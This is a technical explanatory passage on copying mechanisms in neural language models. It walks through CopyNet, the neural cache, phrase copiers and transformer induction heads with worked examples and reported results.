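The vectors $w_v$ and the matrix $W_c$ are learned. Gu and colleagues computed the copy scores from the encoder states, and not from the word embeddings, because the states also reflect where each word stands. All the scores then go through one softmax:

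$$P(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(y)} + \sum_{j:\, x_j = y} e^{\psi_c(j)}\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_{v} e^{\psi_g(v)} + \sum_{j} e^{\psi_c(j)}$$

A word outside the vocabulary has only the copy terms, and a word that is missing from the source has only the vocabulary term.

For example, let the vocabulary contain only A, C and the placeholder for unknown words, with scores of 1, 1 and 0. Let the copy scores for the source A B C be 0, 3 and 1. The exponentials add up to $Z = 30.2$, so

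$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{e^3}{30.2} = 0.66, \qquad P(\text{C}) = \frac{e^1 + e^1}{30.2} = 0.18$$

The remaining probability is 0.12 for A and 0.03 for the placeholder. B is the most likely output even though it is not in the vocabulary.

Copying supplies 0.79 of the total probability here. That share depends on how the two sets of scores compare and on the length of the source, whereas a pointer-generator's gate would have computed it in advance. Adding ten source words with copy scores of 0 would raise copying's share to 0.84 and lower B's probability to 0.50, without changing any existing score. Godey and Artzi point out this dependence on the number of positions in their own version of the shared softmax.

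Like the pointer-generator, CopyNet trains without labels for when to copy. If the source doesn't contain the correct word, every copy score takes probability from that word through $Z$, so training lowers the copy scores. Gu and colleagues found that one of the two routes usually supplied most of the probability for a given word.

### The selective read

To continue a copied phrase, the decoder has to know where in the source its last word came from. An ordinary decoder receives only the embedding of that word, which is the same wherever the word stood. For words outside the vocabulary, the embedding doesn't even identify the word, since they all share the placeholder's embedding. CopyNet therefore gives the decoder a second vector, which Gu and colleagues call the selective read:

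$$\zeta(y_{t-1}) = \sum_{\tau} \rho_\tau h_\tau, \qquad \rho_\tau = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{K}\, p_{t-1}(\text{copy } \tau) & \text{if } x_\tau = y_{t-1} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model finds every source position that holds the last output word and averages the encoder states there. It weights each state by the previous step's probability of copying from that position, and $K$ normalizes the weights to add up to one. If the word isn't in the source, the selective read is a vector of zeros.

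Suppose the source is A B C and the decoder has just output A. Only position 1 holds an A, so $\rho = (1, 0, 0)$ and the selective read is $h_1$. The decoder combines $h_1$ with the embedding of A, the context vector from ordinary attention and its own previous state to form its new state $s_t$, then computes the copy scores from $s_t$. In a well-trained model, a decoder state built from $h_1$ gives the highest score to position 2, so the output is B. At the next step the selective read is $h_2$, which leads to C in the same way.

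Gu and colleagues describe this cycle as "moving one step to the right", where the selective read supplies a location and the decoder's state update adds one to it. The formulas don't include this addition, so the model has to learn it. It can do so because the encoder reads the source in both directions, which lets $h_1$ encode that B comes next and $h_2$ encode that A came before. The decoder and the matrix $W_c$ can then learn to match the two.

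The weights matter when a word occurs more than once in the source. Suppose the source is A B A C, the model has just written A, and the probabilities of copying it from positions 1 and 3 were 0.1 and 0.3. The selective read is then $0.25\,h_1 + 0.75\,h_3$, which favours C as the next word. Equal weights would favour neither B nor C. Gu and colleagues found that the weights often concentrated on a single position. A source word matches only if it is identical to the last output, whether that output was copied or generated from the vocabulary.

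Gu and colleagues present this account of the addressing as a hypothesis and say that it is hard to verify directly. Their main evidence is that a trained CopyNet can copy fairly long stretches full of out-of-vocabulary words. These words give the encoder almost no information about meaning, so the model must be tracking location. This is good evidence of location tracking, but it doesn't show that the selective read is responsible. The decoder's recurrent state or its ordinary attention could also track location, and Gu and colleagues compared CopyNet only with models that lacked both the copy scores and the selective read. The pointer-generator, which has no selective read, learned to copy whole sentences from news articles. Godey and Artzi also left out the selective read when they tested a shared softmax in a small transformer, and perplexity still fell from 16.34 to 15.88.

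### CopyNet's results on random strings

To test copying without help from meaning, Gu and colleagues generated artificial rules such as

$$\text{a b } \mathbf{x} \text{ c d } \mathbf{y} \text{ e f} \;\rightarrow\; \text{g h } \mathbf{x} \text{ m}$$

where **x** and **y** stand for random strings of 1 to 15 symbols. They used 200 rules with 200 instances each, half for training and half for testing, and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. The baselines were encoder-decoder models without and with attention.

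| What the rule does with the strings | Encoder-decoder | With attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops **x** | 100% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Copies **x** once | 3.3% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Copies **x** twice | 1.5% | 22.3% | 98.3% |
| Copies **x**, drops **y** | 2.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Copies **x** and **y** | 0.0% | 2.6% | 77.5% |

All the symbols came from a vocabulary of 1,000, so missing vocabulary entries can't explain the baselines' failures. The attention model was right 69.4% of the time when it had to copy a string once, but only 22.3% when it had to copy it twice. If the two copies had failed independently, the second figure would have been about 48%. CopyNet scored higher for copying a string twice than for copying it once, which suggests that differences of a few points depend on the particular rules in each group. It did worst when the source contained two strings. Training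 and test used the same rules, so the scores measure how well the models copied new strings, not whether they could work out a new rule.

A test on short dialogues separated familiar from unfamiliar material more directly. Gu and colleagues collected 173 patterns, such as answering "hi, my name is **x**" with "hi, **x**", and filled them with names, dates and similar phrases. When the same phrases could appear in both training and the test, CopyNet's top answer was exactly right 61.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the attention model. When none of the test phrases had appeared in training, CopyNet fell to 50.5% and the attention model to 13.5%. Much of the attention model's success therefore depended on having seen the phrases in training.

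On summaries of Chinese news posts, CopyNet had a ROUGE-1 score of 35.0, compared with 29.9 for the best attention baseline. Gu and colleagues noted that CopyNet could not be applied directly to translation because it copies source words unchanged.

### The neural cache

Once a word has appeared in a document, it is much more likely to appear again. "Tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers, but only 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia as a whole. Speech recognition researchers began using this fact in the late 1980s in cache models, which raise the probability of words from the recent text. The simplest cache model counts how often each word has occurred, regardless of which words came before it.

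Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, made the cache depend on context. As a recurrent language model reads, their method stores pairs $(h_i, x_{i+1})$: the hidden state after word $i$, together with the word that came next. To predict the word after position $t$, it compares the current state with every stored one:

$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{1}[x_{i+1} = w]\, \exp(\theta\, h_t^\top h_i)$$

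$$p(w) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \lambda\, p_{\text{cache}}(w)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta$ controls how much a close match counts. With $\theta = 0$, all past words count equally, and the method becomes the old word-counting cache. The number $\lambda$ is a fixed gate between the cache and the vocabulary.

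In the text A B C A, the cache holds $(h_1, \text{B})$, $(h_2, \text{C})$ and $(h_3, \text{A})$. The current state, $h_4$, comes just after the second A, so it should be most similar to $h_1$, which comes just after the first. If the three values of $\theta\, h_4^\top h_i$ are 3, 1 and 0, the cache gives B a probability of 0.84, C 0.11 and A 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and a vocabulary probability of 0.1 for B, the final probability of B is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.84 = 0.32$. The match at position 1 predicts the word at position 2 because the cache stores each state with the word that followed it.

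This arrangement also explains why the cache needs no training of its own. The pointer sentinel model of Merity and colleagues gives probability to a word according to the state the network had after reading that word. To predict B after A B C A, its query has to match the state after B, but the query is computed from the current state, which follows an A. The model therefore needs a learned matrix to turn one into the other. The neural cache compares the current state with the state after the first A. The network uses each of these states to predict the next word, so a plain dot product is enough to compare them. States that follow different words can also match if they lead to similar predictions.

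Grave and colleagues trained their networks without the cache and added it only for testing. They chose $\theta$ and $\lambda$ on separate validation text. The table gives perplexities.

| Test | Recurrent network | With neural cache |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 82.3 | 72.1 |
| WikiText-2, cache of 100 words | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| WikiText-2, cache of 2,000 words | 99.3 | 68.9 |
| WikiText-103, cache of 2,000 words | 48.7 | 40.8 |
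| text8 | 121.8 | 99.9 |
| LAMBADA, development set | 4,088 | 138 |
| LAMBADA, control set | 94 | 129 |

With 100 words of history on WikiText-2, the cache came within a point of the pointer sentinel model's 80.8. A lookup with two adjustable numbers thus did about as well as a pointer with trained parameters. The cache also needed little enough computation to extend to 2,000 words, which accounts for its clear lead at that length. Grave and colleagues also tried normalizing the vocabulary and cache scores together, as in CopyNet, and got slightly worse results than with the fixed mixture.

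The LAMBADA results show the drawback of a fixed gate. In this dataset, the model has to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. That word appears earlier in the passage in more than 83% of the development set but only 14% of the control set. The cache helped a lot on the development set and hurt on the control set, because $\lambda$ gave it the same influence whether or not there was anything to copy. Grave and colleagues suggested making $\lambda$ depend on the current hidden state, which would turn it into a learned gate.

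Later work enlarged the store. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) used approximate search to handle millions of past states. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) filled the store from the training data instead of the current document. For WikiText-103, this meant 103 million pairs of a context vector and the word that followed it. Adding the lookup to a trained transformer lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a model that matches exact runs of words instead lowered it by only about 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from matching contexts that were similar but not identical.

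Khandelwal and colleagues also tried the original neural cache, restricted to the current document, on the same transformer. Perplexity fell by only 2%, from 18.65 to 18.27, compared with 16% for the recurrent network trained on the same dataset. They suggested that transformers may learn to do such lookups with their own attention. By 2026 the gain had disappeared. When Godey and Artzi added a tuned neural cache to a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer, perplexity stayed at 9.17, and the best setting gave the cache a weight of at most 0.002. These results indicate that the cache had become redundant, but not what in the transformer had replaced it.

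### Copying the next word as an explicit operation

CopyNet has to learn the step to the next source word. Some later designs built it in, or avoided it by copying several words at once. The Sequential Copying Networks of Zhou and colleagues, which point to the start and end of a phrase, do the latter. A small recurrent network uses the chosen start to form the query for the end. With $p_c$ for the gate's probability of copying, the probability of copying the phrase is

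$$p_c \times p_{\text{start}} \times p_{\text{end}}$$

The model then runs the copied words through the decoder, which would otherwise have no record of them when it chose the next word.

In one example, a model that copied word by word shortened the name of Guyana's president, Cheddi Jagan, to "jagan", while the phrase copier reproduced his title and full name. The average gains were modest. On a headline test that kept its rare words and numbers, ROUGE-1 rose from 46.52 with word-by-word copying to 47.13 with phrase copying. When the task was generating questions about a text, BLEU rose from 12.18 to 13.02.

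Copying whole phrases complicates training because a model can produce the same output in many ways. It can copy "a b" as one phrase, copy the two words separately, or generate either from the vocabulary. In *Copy That! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2020) trained their model to maximise the total probability of all the ways to produce the correct text. This favours long copies, since each separate decision gives some probability to mistakes. If every correct decision had a probability of 0.9, copying 20 words one by one would have a probability of about 0.12, compared with 0.9 for copying the whole phrase at once. When they instead rewarded any correct next action, without considering the rest of the text, the model mostly copied one word at a time.

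*CopyNext* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2020) kept word-by-word copying but made the one-step shift a separate output. At each step, the decoder can point to a source position, output a label, or output a special symbol that means "copy the word after the one you copied last". With the source A B C, the model might point to position 1 to copy A, then output the symbol twice to copy B and C. It keeps the exact position of its last copy, so it does not have to search for A again. If that position was $i$, the decoder's next input is the encoder state at $i + 1$. The designers fixed the size and direction of the step, and training determines only when to take it.

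Singh and colleagues used the model to find names, dates and similar expressions in news text, including expressions nested inside others, such as "last" and "year" inside "last year". They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds. A plain encoder-decoder model scored 75.4, a version that pointed to every word separately scored 83.5, and the version with the next-word symbol scored 86.7. The best earlier system, which searches all the possibilities, scored 91.4 but took almost 17 times as long.

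## Induction heads: copying by two attention heads in sequence

A transformer with no pointer, selective read or cache can still copy with its attention heads. Elhage and colleagues worked out one way this happens by studying models small enough to analyse through their weights, with one or two layers, usually 12 heads per layer, and no feedforward layers. In the two-layer models, some second-layer heads, called induction heads, followed the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. They relied on a previous-token head in the first layer, which writes information about the preceding token into each position. An induction head uses this information to find and copy the token whose preceding token matches the current one.

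### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention head's query and key matrices matter only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the value and output matrices only through theirs, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ and the head's output at position $i$ are

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \operatorname{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

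The weights that decide where the head attends form its QK circuit, and the weights that decide what it writes form its OV circuit. In the first layer, $x_i$ is just the embedding of one token, so both circuits can be written as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Here $W_E$ holds the embeddings and $W_U$ holds the output vectors that turn the stream into logits. The QK table gives the score between any two tokens. The OV table shows how attending to one token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A head copies if attending to a token mainly raises that same token's logit.

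### The limit of a single layer

One-layer models can already copy in a limited way. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were significantly copying. These heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on the training data. If the current token is "R", for example, a head may attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph", which completes the name. This resembles induction, but it depends on a stored association between particular tokens, so it would fail for arbitrary A and B.

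The separation of the two circuits also causes a characteristic mistake. Suppose both "in" and "at" make a head attend to an earlier "keep", and its OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. A head that supports "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" in this way must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output depends only on the token it attends to.

No head in a single layer can follow the induction rule itself. Compare two texts with the same tokens:

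$$\text{A B D C A} \rightarrow \text{B}, \qquad \text{D B A C A} \rightarrow \text{C}$$

In the texts A B D C A and D B A C A, B is at position 2, C is at position 4, and the current token is the A at position 5. An induction head should attend more to B in the first text, where B follows the earlier A, and more to C in the second, where C follows it. But a first-layer head computes each score only from the current token, the token being scored, and their positions. These are the same in both texts for B and for C, so if B gets more attention than C in one text, it also does in the other.

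Adding heads to the same layer doesn't help, since none of them can build on another's output. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in the ordinary one-layer transformers they trained. One-layer transformers did form them when the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the preceding token's key.

### Two heads, worked through on A B C A

The circuit is easier to follow if each token has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that token and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Real embeddings are not one-hot, but the steps are the same.

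In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the vector of that preceding token into a separate part of the stream, so it doesn't overwrite the position's own token. Position 2 now holds the information that its token is B and that the token before it was A.

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token and the key at each position from what the first layer wrote there about the preceding token. At position 4, the query is A. In this example, a key that matches the query scores 5 and any other key scores 0.

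| Position | Token | Key (the preceding token) | Score for the query A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on position 2 is $e^5 / (e^5 + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4 \approx 0.98$. The previous-token head has already moved each token's information forward by one position, so the induction head does not need to shift it again.

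The induction head's OV circuit then reads the token at position 2, which is B, and raises B's logit. Suppose it adds 4 times each token's attention weight to that token's logit. B gains 3.92, A gains 0.05 from its two positions together, and C gains 0.03. If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary and all their logits started at zero, the probability of B would rise from 0.33 to 0.96. In a real model, other heads and layers also add to the logits, so the attention weight of 0.98 doesn't determine B's final probability.

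The induction head's QK circuit uses the information at position 2 that A came before, and its OV circuit uses B. Each circuit can ignore the token the other uses, so the rule works for any pair of tokens.

A token may also have had different successors earlier in the sequence. In A B A C A, both B and C have A as their key, so each gets an attention weight of about 0.495. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports that, in one two-layer model, the head slightly favoured the later successor. A longer match can also favour one successor. In X A B Y A C X A, the last two tokens are X A, which only B has followed. If a match on the token before the current one adds another 5 to the score, B scores 10 and C scores 5, so B gets about 99% of the attention.

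### The matching term and the eigenvalue test

Two attention heads compose when the later head uses the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguish K-composition, Q-composition and V-composition, according to whether the later head uses that output in its key, query or value. The simplest kind of induction head uses K-composition with a previous-token head.

The match appears as a separate term in the induction head's scores. After the first layer, the stream at each position is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. Substituting this sum into $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives many terms. One of them combines the current token's embedding, on the query side, with the previous-token head's output, on the key side:

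$$t_i^\top\, W \sum_k A^{\text{prev}}_{jk}\, t_k, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Here $t_i$ is the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$, and "prev" marks the attention weights and OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention one position back, the sum is $t_{j-1}$, and the term becomes $t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}$, which compares the current token with the token before position $j$. In the worked example, $W$ has 5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

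Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. The identity, $\text{Id}$, means the query's information comes from its own position, and $A^{h_{-1}}$ means the key's information comes from one position earlier. $W$ determines how the two combine into a score. A head that matches longer sequences of tokens can also use the term $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, which compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate.

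According to this theory, an induction head needs a $W$ that gives high scores to identical tokens and an OV table that makes tokens raise their own logits. Both matrices should map tokens roughly onto themselves. To test for this in tables with billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

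For an OV table, $v$ stands for a weighted mix of tokens, such as the different spellings of one word. A positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this mix raises the logits of the same mix, while a negative $\lambda$ means that it lowers them. Olsson and colleagues later summarized how positive the eigenvalues of a head's OV matrix are by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values:

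$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and about 0 for a random matrix, where positive and negative ones balance out.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but don't prove it. For example, the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its ratio is 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such cases exist. They also looked at the diagonals of the tables and at how often a token raised its own logit the most, and these checks agreed with the eigenvalues.

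In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching term and the OV table. They considered whether this result was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. The test could have failed, because strong composition means only that the later head reads much of what the earlier one wrote. It doesn't make the eigenvalues positive, and it has no bearing on the OV table.

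### The corrected composition diagram

To find out which heads composed, Elhage and colleagues measured the overlap between what each first-layer head wrote and what each second-layer head read. For K-composition the measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}$$

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The published diagram showed a simple structure in which one first-layer head composed with several second-layer heads, always through their keys.

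The diagram was wrong because of a bug in the software library, which reordered the matrices in each product to save computation. This is harmless when calculating eigenvalues, but it changes the norm. As a result, the library measured how much the induction head's query used the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to. The circuit requires this, so the diagram highlighted it and hid other kinds of composition.

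In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but it's no longer the only significant connection. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The worked example therefore shows the minimal circuit, and even this small model's circuit is more complex. The bug affected no other diagram. In a separate test, removing every path through the OV circuits of two heads in a row had little effect on the loss, which supports setting V-composition aside in this model.

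### When nothing matches

In the text A B C D, the query D matches none of the keys, so all four scores are 0. The softmax would spread the attention evenly, and the head would raise the logits of A, B, C and D equally. Induction heads avoid this by attending to a default position. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, this position held a special token at the start of every text.

Suppose the start token in the worked example scores 3 for every query. With no match, it gets $e^3/(e^3+4)$, or 83% of the attention. When the text is A B C A, B still scores 5 and gets 87%, while the start token gets 12%. Because the start token's score is between those of a match and a mismatch, the head copies when there is a match and otherwise attends mostly to the start token.

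When a head puts most of its attention on the default position, it writes almost nothing, because the value vector there is small. Attention weights alone can therefore be misleading, so Elhage and colleagues drew their diagrams with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position.

### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has induction heads that work differently. In this version, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies the position of that occurrence into the current token's residual stream. The induction head adds one to this position when forming its query, so it attends to the token after the previous occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call such operations on positions pointer arithmetic. This is Q-composition because the induction head uses the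 copied position in its query.

In A B C A, the earlier head at position 4 finds the A at position 1 and copies the vector that stands for "position 1". If the vector for position $j$ is $p_j = (\cos 90^\circ j,\ \sin 90^\circ j)$, then $p_1$ is $(0, 1)$. The induction head's weights can turn $p_1$ by 90 degrees to give $(-1, 0)$, which is $p_2$. Using the result as its query, the head gets dot products of 0, 1, 0 and $-1$ with $p_1$ to $p_4$. Multiplied by 5, these give position 2 about 99% of the attention, and the OV circuit raises B as before.

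With a single angle, positions 1 and 5 would have the same vector, so a longer text needs vectors that combine many angles. GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead of calculating them from a formula, but the head still has to turn one position's vector into the next position's vector.

In this route, the earlier head finds the match and the induction head makes the one-step shift. A previous-token head instead makes the shift first, at every position, and the induction head then finds the match.

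Pointer arithmetic is possible only if the stream contains position information for a head to copy. The models of Elhage and colleagues added this information only when computing queries and keys, so a head could use it to decide where to attend but could not pass it on. Rotary position encoding, which is widely used in newer models, has the same limitation. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* adds that heads using pointer arithmetic seem to form less easily than those using K-composition.

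### A definition based on behaviour

The weights of larger models are much harder to interpret, partly because their feedforward layers also change the stream. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens, regardless of how it does it. The head has to meet two conditions:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
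- Copying: it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

In the published definition, the attended tokens "were followed by" the current token. This reverses the order, but the meaning is clear from the next sentence, in which the head attends to the token that induction predicts will come next.

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues took 25 random tokens, repeated them four times after a start token, and recorded how much attention each head put on the correct positions. To measure copying, they used 25 random tokens without repetition and calculated how much of the total increase in logits went to the attended token. A copying score of 1 means the head raises only that token's logit, and a score of $-1$ means it raises only the logits of other tokens.

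The scores form a continuum. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that repeated text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which attended to matching words in a translated sentence, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Some heads in the larger models scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying. They attend to the same positions as induction heads but lower the attended token's logit, so they don't meet the definition.

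Under this definition, "induction head" refers only to the head that makes the final copy. That head may use pointer arithmetic or rely on a previous-token head, and a high score in a large model doesn't show which. In small attention-only models, the scores agreed closely with the eigenvalue measures, so the behaviour and the two-head circuit occurred together.

### Testing the explanation

Olsson and colleagues measured what individual heads contribute to a model's predictions by removing them one at a time. They carried out more than 50,000 of these ablations on small models at different stages of training. They ran each model once and saved all its attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head using the saved weights. For each model, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The 500th is normally easier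 to predict because the model has more text to draw on.

In small attention-only models, almost all of this advantage came from the induction heads, and removing most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text, so when a model is less able to use general knowledge, the earlier text improves its predictions more.

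These ablations measure what induction heads output, but they can't show that the heads depend on a previous-token head. Because the attention weights stay fixed, an induction head still attends to the right position after the previous-token head is removed. The results are also harder to interpret in models with feedforward layers, where removing a head can disturb later computations in ways unrelated to its normal role. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models.

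Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the two heads more directly. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, he described replacing each head's attention with the simple pattern the theory predicts. Removing a head raises the model's loss, and he measured how much of that increase the pattern recovered. If the loss is 3.0 with the head intact and 3.2 without it, a pattern that brings the loss down to 3.07 has recovered 65% of the increase.

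| Head | Attention pattern used instead | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head | The token after an exact one-token match, or the first token | about 65% |
| Induction head | The same, plus matches on two tokens in a row | about 75% |

The simple description of the previous-token head was almost complete. The one for the induction head captured most of the useful behaviour but left a quarter of the difference unexplained, even after Scherlis included longer matches. The test left the OV circuit unchanged, so it measured only how well the description predicts where the head attends. Scherlis also found that the OV circuit raised the scores of some tokens similar in meaning to the attended one, which exact copying would not do.

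In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood researchers then applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces parts of the model's internal calculations with values from other texts wherever a proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation has left out something the model uses. According to the reading notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a simple account of the induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model preserved only 35% of the performance. A revised account, which allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and changed which information their queries and values depended on, preserved 86%. Even in a two-layer model, induction heads therefore use more of the context than the A B C A example suggests.

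Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. When he repeated a paragraph from *Harry Potter*, at almost every token in the second copy these heads attended to the token that had followed the same token in the first copy.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, tested whether previous-token heads appear in earlier layers than induction heads. They trained transformers on sequences of random vectors, where the last vector correlates with exactly one earlier vector and the model has to output a version of the vector that followed it. The models had 2 to 32 layers and used designs based on GPT-2 and Llama 3. Whenever a model learned the task, it had heads that scored highly as previous-token and induction heads, and the previous-token heads were always in an earlier layer.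 The result also shows that the heads can match correlated vectors, not just identical tokens. Gonon and colleagues designed the task to rule out shortcuts, so the result doesn't show how often models trained on ordinary text use the same circuit.

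## How the designed copiers and the induction head differ, part by part

The table compares four mechanisms on the five questions. In each case, the text is A B C A and the next token should be B. For the pointer-generator and CopyNet, A B C is the source and the second A is the last word written.

| Question | Pointer-generator | CopyNet | Neural cache | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match? | Whatever attention learns to favour | An identical word, by a fixed rule | A similar hidden state, by a dot product | Whatever the QK circuit learns, usually the same token |
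| Where does the one-step shift happen? | No set place | In the decoder's next state | In storage, which pairs B with the state before it | In an earlier head, which marks B's position with "A came before" |
| What does it carry over? | The word itself | The word itself | The word itself | A vector |
| How does that reach the output? | As added probability | As an added term in a shared softmax | As added probability | As an addition to the logits |
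| When does it copy? | A learned gate decides | Copy scores compete with vocabulary scores | Always, with a fixed weight | When a match outscores the default position |

The designed copiers and the induction head are most similar in how they find a match and move to what follows it, and they differ most in what they copy and how it reaches the output.

### Where the match and the shift take place

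To predict B, a model has to connect the positions of the second A and B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that these positions start with no information in common, so a transformer needs two layers for the task. Either the identity of the first A moves forward into the key at B's position, or the location of the first A moves into the current query.

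The neural cache and the usual induction head both put the shift in the key, and they do so at every position before any search takes place. Grave and colleagues use the hidden state stored with B as B's key, much as a previous-token head makes A part of the key at B's position. However, the cache's key summarizes everything the network has read so far, while the simplest induction head's key holds a single token.

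CopyNet and the pointer-arithmetic version of the induction head both put the shift in the query. They first find the earlier A, then search for the position after it. In the induction-head version, a separate head finds the earlier A. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls this head a duplicate-token head.

CopyNet's match corresponds only partly to a duplicate-token head. It is a fixed test, $x_\tau = y_{t-1}$, with no trainable parameters, so "Nigeria" can never match "Nigerian". A duplicate-token head has to learn its comparison and may learn a looser one. CopyNet also applies the test only in the selective read. It determines what to copy using learned scores, so the decoder can copy a word without any match, as it must at the start of a phrase.

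The evidence for a shift in the query is also limited in both cases. Gu and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis, and Olsson and colleagues mention the evidence from GPT-2 only briefly. GPT-2 also has the usual kind of induction head. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a previous-token head in one GPT-2 layer that feeds the key of an induction head in the next layer.

The pointer-generator makes a single search and has no separate component for the match or the shift. Its query comes from the decoder's state, which reflects the A just written, and the encoder's state at B reflects the A before it. Training could therefore put the shift in the query, in the key or partly in both.

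### Adding probability and adding to a logit

In all three designed copiers, copying adds to the probability that a word gets from the vocabulary. An induction head adds to a logit instead. Let $z_v$ be the logit that token $v$ would have without the head, and let $\Delta_v$ be what the head adds to it. Then:

$$P(v) \propto e^{z_v + \Delta_v} = e^{z_v} \times e^{\Delta_v}$$

The head therefore multiplies what the token gets from the rest of the model.

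Suppose an induction head adds 4 to B's logit, which multiplies B's odds by $e^4$, or about 55. This would raise B's probability from 0.1 to 0.86, but from 0.0001 to only 0.005. A pointer-generator with a gate of 0.3 and all its attention on B gives B a probability of at least 0.7 in both cases. The pointer can make a word likely even if the vocabulary distribution gives it almost no probability, while the induction head's effect depends on what the rest of the model predicts.

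Multiplication also exaggerates majorities. Suppose A has occurred three times, followed twice by B and once by C, and attention falls equally on the three successors. A pointer distribution makes B twice as likely as C. If an induction head adds 4 times the total attention on each token to that token's logit, B's logit rises by 1.33 more than C's. If the two logits were equal before, B is now 3.8 times as likely as C.

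A pointer outputs the word at the chosen position. An induction head reads a vector there and has to write a different vector, one that the output layer will give a high score for B. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this step as a remapping from the token's input embedding to its output embedding. The head's weights have to perform this remapping for every token the head can copy. For some heads, later layers may do part of it. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues studied did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, even when it attended to the matching word in the other language. They guessed that later layers process its output further.

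### When a token has had two successors

In the text A B A C A, both B and C have followed A. CopyNet favours the token after whichever A it copied last. The simplest induction head has no record of which A was copied, so it divides its attention about equally between B and C. The neural cache compares whole hidden states, so it favours the token that followed the context most similar to the current one.

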